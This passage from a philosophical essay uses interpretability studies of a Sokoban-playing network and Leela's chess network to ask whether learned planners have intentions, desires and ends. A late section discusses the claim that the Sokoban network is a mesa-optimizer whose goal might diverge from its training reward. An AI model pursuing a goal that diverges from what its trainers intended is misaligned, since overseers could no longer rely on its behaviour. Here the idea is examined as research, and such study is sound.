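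With these rules, an exact tie would last forever. The real network avoids this because its weights make "down" strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does. In the invented example, raising the self-strengthening figure for "down" from 1.5 to 1.6 would take "down" from 0.50 to 0.55 at the first tick while "right" stayed at 0.50, and the lead would then grow.

To check that the inhibition removes the losing route, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. The inhibition emerged after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The researchers found a similar pattern, with some variation, in four more networks they trained separately.

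The network can drop one of two routes well before it would have to take it, much as the café customer can stop considering coffee before the waiter comes. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and in the two-route level the competition at the box's square was over by the end of the second step. This timing bears on whether removing one route amounts to settling on the other. Any agent that can make only one move at a time needs some way to pick one, even if it has only desires, so competition that took place only at the instant of moving would be little evidence of intention.

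The losing route may not disappear completely. Taufeeque and colleagues note that one path channel seems to hold alternative paths as well as the chosen one, and that disabling it makes solutions slightly longer on some levels. They say something similar about another channel, but with a question mark. If these channels do store the losing routes, the network has something like the desire of the customer who still wants coffee while she drinks her tea. Other channels could still hold an intention, since a person can intend one thing while desiring another.

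The longer route sometimes wins. In another level, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both, and the longer one won because it arrived at the meeting point with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. Short routes normally win because they take less time to complete. Once a route is complete, its activation rises and the competition removes the others. The network therefore settles on a route, but not necessarily the best one.

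### What the network carries over between moves

The same winner could emerge afresh at every move, if the network rebuilt its route from the board each time.

FAR.AI also trained a ResNet, a single stack of layers with no memory, so it has to start from nothing at each move. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that a probe could still read the ResNet's future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5, and could predict about 80 per cent of them 50 steps ahead. So the long-range predictions that researchers obtained from the DRC network do not show that it sticks to a plan, because a network that computes its choice afresh at every step can also be predictable 50 steps ahead.

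However, the DRC network evidently relies on stored routes, and the current board is a poor substitute for them. The network solved far fewer levels when the 2025 team kept erasing what its path channels had carried over.

This rules out recomputation from scratch, but it doesn't establish commitment. Someone doing long division on paper will go wrong if a colleague keeps rubbing out her working. She uses the written digits to avoid repeating earlier steps, but she hasn't resolved to keep them, and she will change one as soon as she sees a mistake. The path channels could be working notes of this kind, useful because a long route takes more ticks to build than one move allows. On Bratman's account, intentions save time in a similar way, but they also resist reconsideration, and erasing the path channels cannot show whether the network's routes do that.

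The long-term channels come closer to an intention about the future. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the second push until the first is over. Then the weights that detect boxes and the character respond to their new positions and cancel the move just made, which frees the square for the stored push.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) argues that commitment includes a time as well as a goal, since an agent that schedules several tasks has to build later plans on the assumption that it will carry out earlier ones at particular times. As far as anyone has shown, the Sokoban network's long-term channels store the order of pushes but not their times, so the second push is only set to come after the first. Experimenters could make the first push unnecessary by moving that box onto its target, then see what happens to the stored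 second push. If the network made that push at once, it would look more like an intention than if the stored push faded.

The winner-takes-all mechanism does not operate among the long-term channels, so the network can store a later push without interference from an earlier one, but nothing forces these channels to exclude rivals. The network's route is therefore probably firmer over the next ten steps than beyond them. Many people plan travel this way too, reserving a seat on tomorrow's train with only a rough idea of the week after.

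### Changing routes and playing for time

The network often revises its routes in the first few steps. In examples from Bush and colleagues, a box's first route led through a corridor, where pushing it in would have shut the character out. Within a few ticks, the network replaced that route with a longer one. In other examples, it first assigned two boxes to the same target. One box could go nowhere else, and the network found another target for the other. Here the route for one box limits the options for another, as intentions should, but this sometimes fails. On one training level described in the 2024 paper, the network alternated two boxes on the same target indefinitely, putting each one on and then taking it off. The researchers say such cases are rare.

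Revising a plan takes time, and the network sometimes acts too early. Bush and colleagues built levels with a target at the mouth of a corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the long corridors, the probes at first showed a plan to make the blocking push. The plan changed only when the path that the network was building backward from the far end had reached the mouth. So even an irreversible push doesn't prove that the network had finished working out its route.

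The network seems to have learned in training to partly make up for a poor plan by taking extra steps while the plan improves. The character sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step lowers the reward by 0.1 points. The FAR.AI group calls this pacing and recorded 13,702 loops on levels of medium difficulty. Most of the loops began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a loop began, with an F1 score of 51.1 against 68.1 at comparable moments outside loops. The F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 outside them.

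Two interventions support the idea that the loops give the network more time to think. When the researchers made the network stand still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with an equal number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the network stood still, while the total time it spent in loops or standing still stayed about the same.

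The network seems to carry little information about its own pacing, since a probe for whether it was in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31.0, against 12.8 for a probe that always predicts a loop. Pacing looks like an agent putting off action until it has made up its mind, but perhaps an unfinished route gives the character no consistent direction to walk in, and training kept this tendency because it helped. That would not count against intention, because on Bratman's account much of the control over people's deliberation also comes from habit.

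The group's most striking example of wavering could also be pacing. On a level with two equally good paths for the character, the network went three steps to the right, came back, and went left, wasting six steps. When the researchers used the probe for the character's movements to favour one path on the first step, the network took that path and did not turn back. This does not establish that a small intervention at the start is enough to commit the network, because after a few steps to the right, the right-hand path is also the shorter one, and a fresh calculation would favour it too. However, a fresh calculation of distance cannot explain why the undisturbed network turned round.

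### When should an agent think again?

Computer scientists who designed artificial agents in the 1980s and 1990s had to decide how firmly agents should hold to their intentions. Several of them worked directly from Bratman's theory. Rao and Georgeff, for instance, distinguished three strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it believes success has become impossible. An open-minded agent drops it when it no longer has the goal.

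Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsideration from revision, since an agent can reopen the question of what to do without changing its answer. In the design that Bratman helped to develop, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and an override lets a few promising ones through for a proper comparison. The override has to take less computation than the comparison, or the agent might as well compare every option.

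Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, presented a simulated world for testing such designs. It has a family resemblance to Sokoban: an agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes that are worth different numbers of points. Unlike Sokoban's targets, the holes come and go. In their version of the override, the agent reconsiders only if

*points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v*,

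where *v* is a number that the experimenter chooses. The higher *v* is, the more firmly the agent keeps to its current hole.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff 1991) used time instead of points. Its cautious agent deliberated again at every tick of the clock, its bold agent only after completing its current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani, who would prefer to call the bold agents stubborn, reports that they did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and that the cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Researchers could now set an agent's level of commitment and measure its effect on the score.

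Nobody set such a number in the Sokoban network, so any commitment it has came from training. In its training levels, the walls and targets never moved, and only its own character moved the boxes. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that boldness works well in a world like that. But the network's first routes are often bad, so it would lose many levels if it kept to them. One might therefore expect training to produce a network that is cautious for the first few steps and bold later.

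There is also reason to expect no boldness at all, because the network runs its three ticks before every move whether or not its route changes, so it saves no computation by not reconsidering its route. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. The Sokoban network's deliberation is not that simple, since long routes take several steps to build, but storing the unfinished work would solve that problem without any resistance to change.

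### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues came closest to testing for this resistance when they changed the walls during a game. In five example levels, they added a wall across the network's planned route, and each time the network formed a new one. So the network is not blindly committed, but this result is consistent with almost every other possibility, including recomputation.

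Removing a wall is more informative. It opens a better route while the old one still works, so a single-minded agent would have no reason to switch. The network switched in three of five examples and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that it may treat some routes as complete and needing no further search. This would be close to settling in Bratman's sense, because the network would have stopped looking for alternatives.

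The timing loosely fits the conjecture, since routes are more likely to be complete later on. In the three levels where the network switched, the wall disappeared after the first step in two and after the second step in one. In the other two levels, it disappeared after the second step in one and after the third in the other. But five handmade levels are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in layout and in how much the new route saved. The published pictures also cover only the first six steps, so the network could have switched later in the other two.

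Other results suggest that the network does not hold firmly to a route. On a nearly empty board, the 2024 team used the probe for box movements to impose a roundabout route for four steps. The network followed it for those steps, then computed a simpler route and took that instead. The researchers suspect that the roundabout route was never properly established, because they changed only the current square and left contradictory information everywhere else. Bush and colleagues found that on some boards with no character, the network formed a plan and lost it completely many steps later. The 2025 paper also reports that moving the character by one square can change which plan the network chooses, even when the new plan is no better, a result its researchers could not explain.

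An intention should resist small temptations but give way when the plan fails, so a network can also be too persistent. On boards much larger than those used in training, activation fades along a route before the route is complete. Strengthening the weights that maintain the hidden state by a factor of 1.2 helped the network finish longer routes. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 board, it got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack when a route did not work.

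### An experiment that would decide

To tell commitment from recomputation, researchers could open a better route midway and measure how much better it has to be before the network takes it. The measurement needs a comparison with the same network on the same board but without a stored route:

1. Start with a level in which a wall leaves one good route for a box. Let the network play until the path channels show a complete route.
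2. Remove the wall, so that a second route opens up. Across many levels, vary the number of pushes it saves, from none to perhaps ten.
3. Make a copy of the network at that moment and clear its memory. Give the original and the copy the same board, with the character and boxes in the same places, and the same generous number of thinking steps.
4. For each saving, record how often each of them takes the new route.

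If the network only recomputes, the original and the copy should switch routes at about the same saving in pushes. Suppose instead that the copy takes the new route in half of the levels when that route saves one push, but the original does so only when the route saves five. The stored route would then have raised the saving needed for a switch by four pushes. This would be like the theatre-goer who would choose the concert if she reconsidered, but goes into the theatre because of her earlier decision. The memoryless ResNet would be a good check on the method, since it cannot show any such resistance to switching.

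The network favours routes that connect early and run straight, which are not always the shortest, so researchers need to specify in what respect a new route is better. Cariani suggests that an agent should reconsider when a new option is sufficiently better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort, with a separate threshold for each respect. Researchers could likewise measure separate switching points for pushes saved, the number of turns, and how soon the new route connects.

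Vanishing walls also complicate the test, because none appeared in training. Researchers could avoid them by leaving both routes open from the start and writing the complete longer route into the network's memory, as the 2025 team did with its two unfinished routes. They could also vary when the better route opens. If Bush and colleagues are right about completed routes, resistance to switching should rise sharply once the parts of the route extending from the box and the target have joined.

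The path channels would show why the network keeps its old route. If the new route never appears there, the network has not reconsidered. Provided that the copy with a cleared memory does find the new route, the old route is then filtering out alternatives, as Bratman says intentions do. If the new route appears and then loses to the old one, the network has reconsidered and kept its original choice. In that case, weakening the inhibition between directions should make it switch more readily. A last set of trials should block the old route with a wall, to check that a network that does not switch to save two or three pushes can still switch when its route leads nowhere.

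## Do the plan features also evaluate, and where are the network's ends?

When two routes compete in the Sokoban network, the one with the higher activation wins. If a higher activation means a better route, the plan features evaluate routes as well as steer behavior, and weighing options against each other is typical of desires. But a route is only a means to an end. The café customer orders tea because she wants tea. Something in the network would have to play the same role as her desire, and it is harder to find than the routes.

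### Activation as a score

Programs that search through possible lines of play usually rank them with a value function, then make the first move of the best one. In *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that the activations in those channels do a similar job. Positive activation from boxes and targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along a route, so what happens at one end affects choices at the other. Other parts of the network can influence the choice by adding or subtracting activation.

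The match is not exact. A search program normally gives each line of play a single score. In the network, each square on a route has its own activation, which depends on its neighbours, so the route's score is a balance among these activations. Each layer has its own version of this score. The network also works out a route for each box separately, so the path channels don't seem to score the level as a whole.

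The most revealing difference concerns route length. In training, the network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Because of the step penalty, a value function should give longer routes lower scores. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the activations do not capture length at all, and that the network usually takes short routes only because they connect sooner.

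An invented example shows how this could go wrong. The last box is four squares to the left of its target, with a wall between them. The box can go up one square, right four and down one, or it can go down three, right four and up three. Each route has two corners, and at each corner the character needs two extra steps to walk round the box.

| Invented example | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
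| Pushes | 6 | 10 |
| Steps, from the first push to the last | 10 | 14 |
| Reward to come (11 points minus 0.1 per step) | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Computations until the two ends meet | 3 | 5 |
| The same, if the lower route starts with six squares complete | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that a route grows by one square at each end in every computation. If both routes start from nothing, the upper one, which also earns more, connects first and wins. With a six-square head start, the lower route wins despite earning 0.4 points less. A value function would rank the upper route higher in both cases, because the reward doesn't depend on how much of a route the network has already worked out.

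In the same way, a walker could find the shorter of two paths without measuring them by sending a friend down each and following whichever friend arrives first. This works if the friends set off together and walk at the same speed.

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory and gave the longer one such a head start. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one, so it made six extra pushes and lost 0.6 points. They conclude that the network prioritizes finding a working route quickly over finding a short one.

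However, one handmade level is weak evidence that activation does not capture length at all. The longer route won there because it was more active, whereas on oversized boards activation fades with distance. The researchers attribute the fading to training, which made the weights only strong enough for routes of familiar size. Neither effect resembles a penalty of 0.1 points per step, but activation evidently depends on length in some conditions.

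The weights may also encode part of the penalty for each step. Corners require extra steps, and the weights favour going straight. Training could have produced this preference because straight routes earned more reward, even if the activations on a finished route don't represent the steps saved.

### Scoring, favouring and selecting

Calling the activations "values" can confuse scoring a route, favouring an outcome and selecting an action. A food critic can score a restaurant highly without wanting to eat there. A diner favours an outcome, such as a good dinner, if she is ready to do various things to bring it about. She selects a restaurant when she books a table, even if she chose it by tossing a coin.

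Some language models seem to contain accurate scores for actions but not use them when choosing what to do. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three models on crossing a five-by-five grid and on shopping in a simulated web store. They trained probes to read from the models' activations which available action was better, then compared the probes' answers with the models' choices. On the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of positions, depending on the model. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2 per cent.

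Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success imitating how activations naturally differ between better and worse options. By using the probe to guide these changes, they raised one model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. It is less clear that the models score actions in any rich sense, because a probe trained on the right answers can combine information that the model never combines itself.

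In the Sokoban network, the activations that score routes also decide between them and determine the pushes. It is less clear that these activations favour an outcome. The negative activation at a wall means that pushing a box into it is impossible, not that doing so would be bad. Much of the score seems to measure whether a route works, which is more like a belief about the board than a desire. In Sokoban, whether a route works is a good substitute for its value. In the invented example, a route that fails loses the 11 points for placing the last box and solving the level, whereas four extra steps lose only 0.4.

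Better evidence of evaluation would come from pushes that are possible but harmful, such as one that leaves a box stuck in a corner. The network often avoids such pushes even when researchers raise the activation for them. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that some of the negative activation in the short-term channels helps prevent such deadlocks, but they have not traced the mechanism in detail. In these cases the score would reflect what a push leads to as well as whether it can happen.

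### A desire first and an intention later?

Perhaps a single plan feature evaluates a route while two routes compete, then acts like an intention once one has won. During the competition, small differences in activation help decide the winner, much as the café customer's desires for tea and coffee compete. Afterwards, the same feature may take on new effects, as her inclination towards tea does once she has decided.

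Something similar seems to happen in people. Peter Carruthers writes on The Brains Blog that an activated motor plan suppresses competing motor activity, and that each more detailed choice then suppresses its own competitors.

McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, gives a more general reason to expect such a change. Beliefs and desires come in degrees, but actions do not, since a person either drinks the whole beer or doesn't. Intentions lie between them, so they look graded when viewed in relation to a person's reasons and all-or-nothing when viewed in relation to her actions. McGinn suggests that there may be two concepts of intention, one for the result of beliefs and desires and one for the immediate trigger of action. In the Sokoban network, the early activity in the box channels would belong with the reasons, and the next-action channels would belong with the action.

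One objection is that the activation still works as a score after the competition, since a wall can still weaken the winning route as it could before. Carruthers notes that people also react to obstacles to their goals, but on his view the reaction comes from emotional systems that interact with the intention, not from the intention itself. A person can therefore be discouraged about a plan and still have it. In the network, the same activation both scores the route and influences behaviour, so anything that lowers the score also weakens the route's influence.

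It is also doubtful that the early activity amounts to a desire. A route is only a means, so the early features could at most be instrumental desires, like the traveller's desire for a cab. There may also be no single moment when they become intentions, because each layer has its own path channels and the long-term channels don't compete.

A gradual change would be no problem if intentions came in degrees. Carruthers thinks they do not, except that a person's values and other intentions can support an intention more or less strongly. Goldstein argues that intentions do come in degrees in *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (2016). In one example, Susan plans visits to 20 cathedrals but can afford only 19 tickets. She is confident that a strike or a closure will prevent at least one visit, so she plans every visit in detail and also plans to skip at least one. Her intentions cannot all succeed,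 yet she seems rational. Goldstein's explanation is that she intends each visit to a high degree, but all 20 together to a very low degree.

Goldstein measures the degree of an intention by how strongly the person is disposed to act on it, to leave the question closed, and to look for means. The strength of each disposition is the proportion of relevant cases in which it would show itself, and the degree of the intention is a weighted sum:

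*degree = a × acting + b × not reconsidering + c × looking for means*

Goldstein leaves the weights open. As an invented example, suppose that they are equal and that researchers make many small disturbances to the network while "down" and "right" are competing. The network goes down in 55 per cent of cases, keeps to the downward route against further disturbance in 40 per cent, and extends it in all of them. The degree is (0.55 + 0.40 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.65. If the first two figures later rise to 98 and 84 per cent, the degree becomes 0.94. The feature would have gone from a partial to a nearly full intention without changing in kind. The degree depends on what the network would do when disturbed, so nobody could read it directly from the activation.

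But if the figures for "right" in the example are at first 45, 40 and 100 per cent, its degree is 0.62, and the two degrees add up to 1.27. Goldstein holds that the degrees of a rational agent obey the rules of probability, so the degrees for two routes that exclude each other should not add up to more than 1. Yet working out two routes before choosing is not irrational. The mistake is probably to count this early work, which seems to be part of deciding, as looking for means to something already intended.

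Richard Holton has a different notion of partial intention, which seems at first to fit the two routes better. Ginet explains in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that Holton calls an intention partial if the person also has an alternative intention aimed at the same end. Someone with overdue library books plans to return them on the way home but knows he may forget, so he also takes his laptop to renew them online. Similarly, two routes may lead one box to the same target.

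Ginet thinks it is enough for the borrower to have a full intention to return the books if he remembers and renew them if he does not. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, objects that Holton has described the cases that need explaining without saying what a partial intention is. Archer suggests that the borrower intends to try each plan.

None of these proposals fits the network's competing routes. As far as anyone has found, the path channels don't represent conditions such as "if the other route fails". Holton's borrower has already packed for both plans, but the network hasn't started to try either route. Its early plan features are best described as options under consideration, and they count as desires only in the thin sense that a stronger option is closer to being chosen.

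### Where the ends might be

If the routes are means, the obvious place to look for ends is the channels that mark the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues identified eight channels that are highly active at targets, though some of them also mark boxes or the character. These channels seem to represent where the targets are, and they follow the board as a belief should. Representing a target's location doesn't require a desire to reach it, just as a map can show where the pharmacies are whether or not anyone wants to visit one.

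These channels are known to stop routes from running past their targets, which is also an odd function for a desire. The weights that start routes at targets take their input from the board image rather than from these channels. When researchers erased what the non-path channels, including these, had carried over, the network solved only slightly fewer levels. But this doesn't show that the network can work without these channels, since it receives the targets again with every new board.

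A more direct test would be to write a false target into the channels at an empty square. If the network then pushed boxes there, that would show that the channels affect where it pushes boxes. But it would be more natural to say that the network was misinformed about the targets than that it had acquired a new desire.

The value output, the network's estimate of its future reward, is another candidate. If it does come from counting squares on the planned paths, it reflects their length, which the path channels don't. But the network doesn't use this output to choose moves, so removing it after training wouldn't change how the network plays. The value output is therefore not a desire on the action-based theory of desire.

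It does better on Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning. Patrick Butlin explains the kind of learning involved in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). In one common method, the system adjusts its estimates according to an error, which in simplified form is

*error = reward + new estimate of future reward − old estimate*

The Sokoban network learned by a related method, in which its value output supplied the estimates. Suppose the estimate is 8.6 before the network pushes a box onto a target and 8.3 afterwards. The reward for that step is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the error is 0.9 + 8.3 − 8.6 = 0.6. The push turned out better than expected, so training makes similar pushes more likely.

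Schroeder's theory also requires that a representation of the thing desired drive the learning. In training, the game program checked whether a box was on a target and issued the reward, so the network's own representations of targets did not generate the reward. And the learning stopped when training ended. On this theory, the finished network probably desires nothing, although the network and the training program together may have come closer to having a desire during training.

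The ends could also lie in the weights, particularly those that start a route at every target. A desire can be a lasting state, since people still want things while they are asleep. But the weights also encode facts about how boxes move, such as that pushing a box right takes it one square to the right, and in a person we would call that a belief. The weights that build routes towards targets therefore combine something like a desire with something like a belief, and nobody has shown how to separate them.

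The network as a whole brings boxes to targets on many different boards, and when a wall blocks one route, it finds another, much as Janet had several ways to get her mango. On the action-based theory, this flexible disposition is the best evidence of a desire in the network. The disposition belongs to the whole system, and no single plan feature has to contain it.

Butlin also attributes goals to whole systems, but on the basis of how they learned. AlexNet, a program that labels images, learned by comparing each answer with the correct one, and its answers did not affect which image came next. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, comes to produce actions because they lead to later rewards. Butlin argues that this history gives the whole system a goal, which it keeps even if engineers stop it learning. By this account, the Sokoban network would have a goal, but a network that had learned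 the same moves purely by imitation would not.

A functionalist may find this hard to accept, because two networks could have identical inner workings and differ only in their history. Butlin also points out that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So even if the account is correct, the Sokoban network could have an end without any particular state that represents it.

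### An end without rivals

Researchers can test whether a desire in the network survives being outweighed only if the network has another end that could outweigh it. But every level in training had the same end and no other.

Sokoban contains small conflicts. To solve a level, the network may have to push a box off a target, losing a point, so that another box can get past. The single end of solving the level would lead it to put the first box back later, so doing this doesn't show that a separate desire was outweighed but survived. The penalty for each step is no better a candidate for a competing end. The FAR.AI group's experiment with a smaller penalty for standing still required retraining, so it did not show one network weighing two ends against each other.

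Researchers could train a network on a version of the game that has targets of different worth, like the holes in Tileworld, and only enough time to reach one. If the board has one target worth five points and another worth three, and the network heads for the five-point target, they could look for a feature that represents a box on the three-point target and check whether it stays active after the network has chosen the other one. Then they could block every route to the five-point target. If the three-point feature had stayed active and now guided the network to its target by whichever route was open, it would meet the main tests for a desire. Erasing that feature in a control network just before the blockage would show whether the feature mattered or the network had simply computed a new plan from the board.

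### A learned optimizer with its own goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from their comparison with a value function. They say the Sokoban network is a real example of a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They point to the network's internal planning process and learned value function. Researchers have worried that a mesa-optimizer's goal might differ from the reward used to train it. Taufeeque and colleagues say the network's value function differs harmlessly from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step.

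Their work on how routes form and compete makes a strong case for the planning process, but the case for a separate goal is weaker. The network leaves out the penalty for each step when it scores routes, but this doesn't show that it is pursuing a different outcome. Similarly, a driver who always follows the signs to the nearest motorway may save time without thinking about time, but that doesn't mean she is heading for a different town.

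To show that the goals differ, researchers would need cases where the training reward favours one outcome and the network pursues another. The 13-square route is a small example, since the network gave up reward to take it, but only after the researchers had written both routes into its memory. In ordinary play, short routes connect sooner, which largely restores the network's preference for them.

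The finished network never receives its reward as an input, which is a simpler reason to say that its goal is to put boxes on targets, not to get reward. If someone changed the game so that placing boxes on targets lost points, the network would keep placing them. But any system that had stopped learning would do the same, even one that ran entirely on habit, so this doesn't support the claim about planning.

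The account of the network is also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of its 96 channels and cannot explain how it determines when to leave one box and work on another. An evaluation of the whole level would be most useful for determining this. The unexplained part of the network may contain such an evaluation, or the network may work without one. For now, the evidence supports calling the network a learned planner, and its goal is easier to find in what the whole network does than in the path channels.

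### Choosing ends and means together

The network works out its routes while it is still choosing between them. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that planning works this way in general, and that Bratman's account is therefore wrong. As the abstract reads him, Bratman holds that people plan only after forming an intention, which ends their deliberation and turns their attention from ends to means. The abstract proposes instead that planning means using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Since people use these simulations to decide what to do, it counts planning as a form of deliberation.

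The evidence comes from experiments in which an early choice affects which later options become available. In an invented version, choosing A leads to room X 70 per cent of the time and to room Y otherwise, and choosing B reverses the odds. The best option in X pays 10 points and the best in Y pays 2. The expected values are

*A = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6*

*B = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4*

If the payment in Y rises to 20, A is worth 13 and B is worth 17, so B becomes the better first choice. People's first choices often respond to such changes. To choose this way, people must already have considered how they would get to each reward. According to the abstract, people select means and ends at the same time, on every scale from deciding to get a drink to deciding how to move an arm towards it.

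Bratman could accept most of this. His account allows the traveller to think about cabs and buses before he decides to fly on Sunday, as long as he afterwards compares only ways of catching that flight and doesn't simulate the whole journey again whenever he learns something new.

Experiments on how people make a first choice do not show whether they stick to it afterwards. To test that, researchers would have to improve an alternative after people had settled on a choice, as with the Sokoban network. If people ignored small improvements that would have changed their decision had they been choosing afresh, this would support Bratman's account over continuous simulation.

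The Sokoban network fits the abstract's definition of planning only loosely. Its weights encode where each push takes a box, which is a simple model of the game, but the path channels don't seem to calculate an expected reward for each outcome. The network does support the idea that means and ends can be selected together. When several targets are open to a box, the box gets its target when a route connects to one, and there is no known earlier stage at which the network picks the target.

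The wider end of getting boxes onto targets is different, because training fixed it before the game began and the network never selects it. Once a box has its route, the network still has to choose how the character will reach each square from which it must push. In this respect the network is more like Bratman's traveller, who has settled on his flight and is looking for a way to the airport.

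## What does look-ahead in the chess network represent?

Unlike a Sokoban player, a chess player has to plan around an opponent's moves. Suppose White can move a knight to the square g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White can then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. A network might find the knight move by looking ahead to the rook move, or it might have learned that knight moves like this one tend to win.

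Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) use this position as their main example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that a strong chess network looks ahead in positions like it. Two later papers examined how far ahead the same network looks and what happens when it finds the right line and then plays something else. None of the three papers addresses whether the network has intentions or desires.

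### The Leela network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure. The search tries out possible continuations, while the network guides which moves it explores and estimates who is winning. Jenner and colleagues studied how the network chooses a move without the search, in a single pass through its layers. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

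The network receives the positions of all the pieces, along with details such as castling rights. Its outputs include a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A program can play without search by making the move with the highest probability in the policy.

Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head calculates a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other. The network's final score for a move depends only on the lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore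 guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at the squares involved.

Each layer runs once per move, and no activations carry over to the next move. The original network receives the seven previous positions and the current one, but these inputs record only where the pieces stood, not the network's earlier calculations. The extra positions would have complicated the experiments, so Jenner and colleagues retrained the network to play equally well from the current position alone. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses the same retrained version. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses the original network with the earlier positions.

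### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so in the example the knight's move is the first, the pawn's the second and the rook's the third. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved but a much smaller network found hard, since an easy puzzle may not require look-ahead. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece.

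The researchers used activation patching to find out which squares hold information that the network needs. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move, such as removing a pawn. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's policy but hardly affected the smaller network's, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

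They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. In the example, h4 mattered most in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers, as if information about the rook's move had travelled to the square where the network scores the knight's move.

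One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry much of this information. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one passing information from the third move's destination to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this single weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

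Other heads seem to compute the consequences of later moves. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing information from the move's destination to any square except the one the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but had less access to its consequences. In 60 per cent of puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

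Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move. Given the knight's destination, g6, the probe scores every square *y* as a possible destination for the third move:

*score of y = (U × activations at y) · (V × activations at g6) + c*

The probe learns *U* and *V*, which are grids of numbers, and the constant *c*. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92 per cent of puzzles. Similar probes trained on a network with random weights did so in 15 per cent.

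These results come from forced lines that Leela gets right, so the probe would probably do worse in ordinary positions. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the one weight in the layer-12 head had less effect than zeroing all the others. Still, patching and blocking the heads changed the network's policy, so in many of these puzzles the network plays the first move partly because of information about the third.

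Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. This matters because the network can hardly be said to settle on one option if it never represented another.

### Seven moves and two lines

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles with lines of seven moves. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, their accuracy was low but higher than on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's destination usually had a small effect. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

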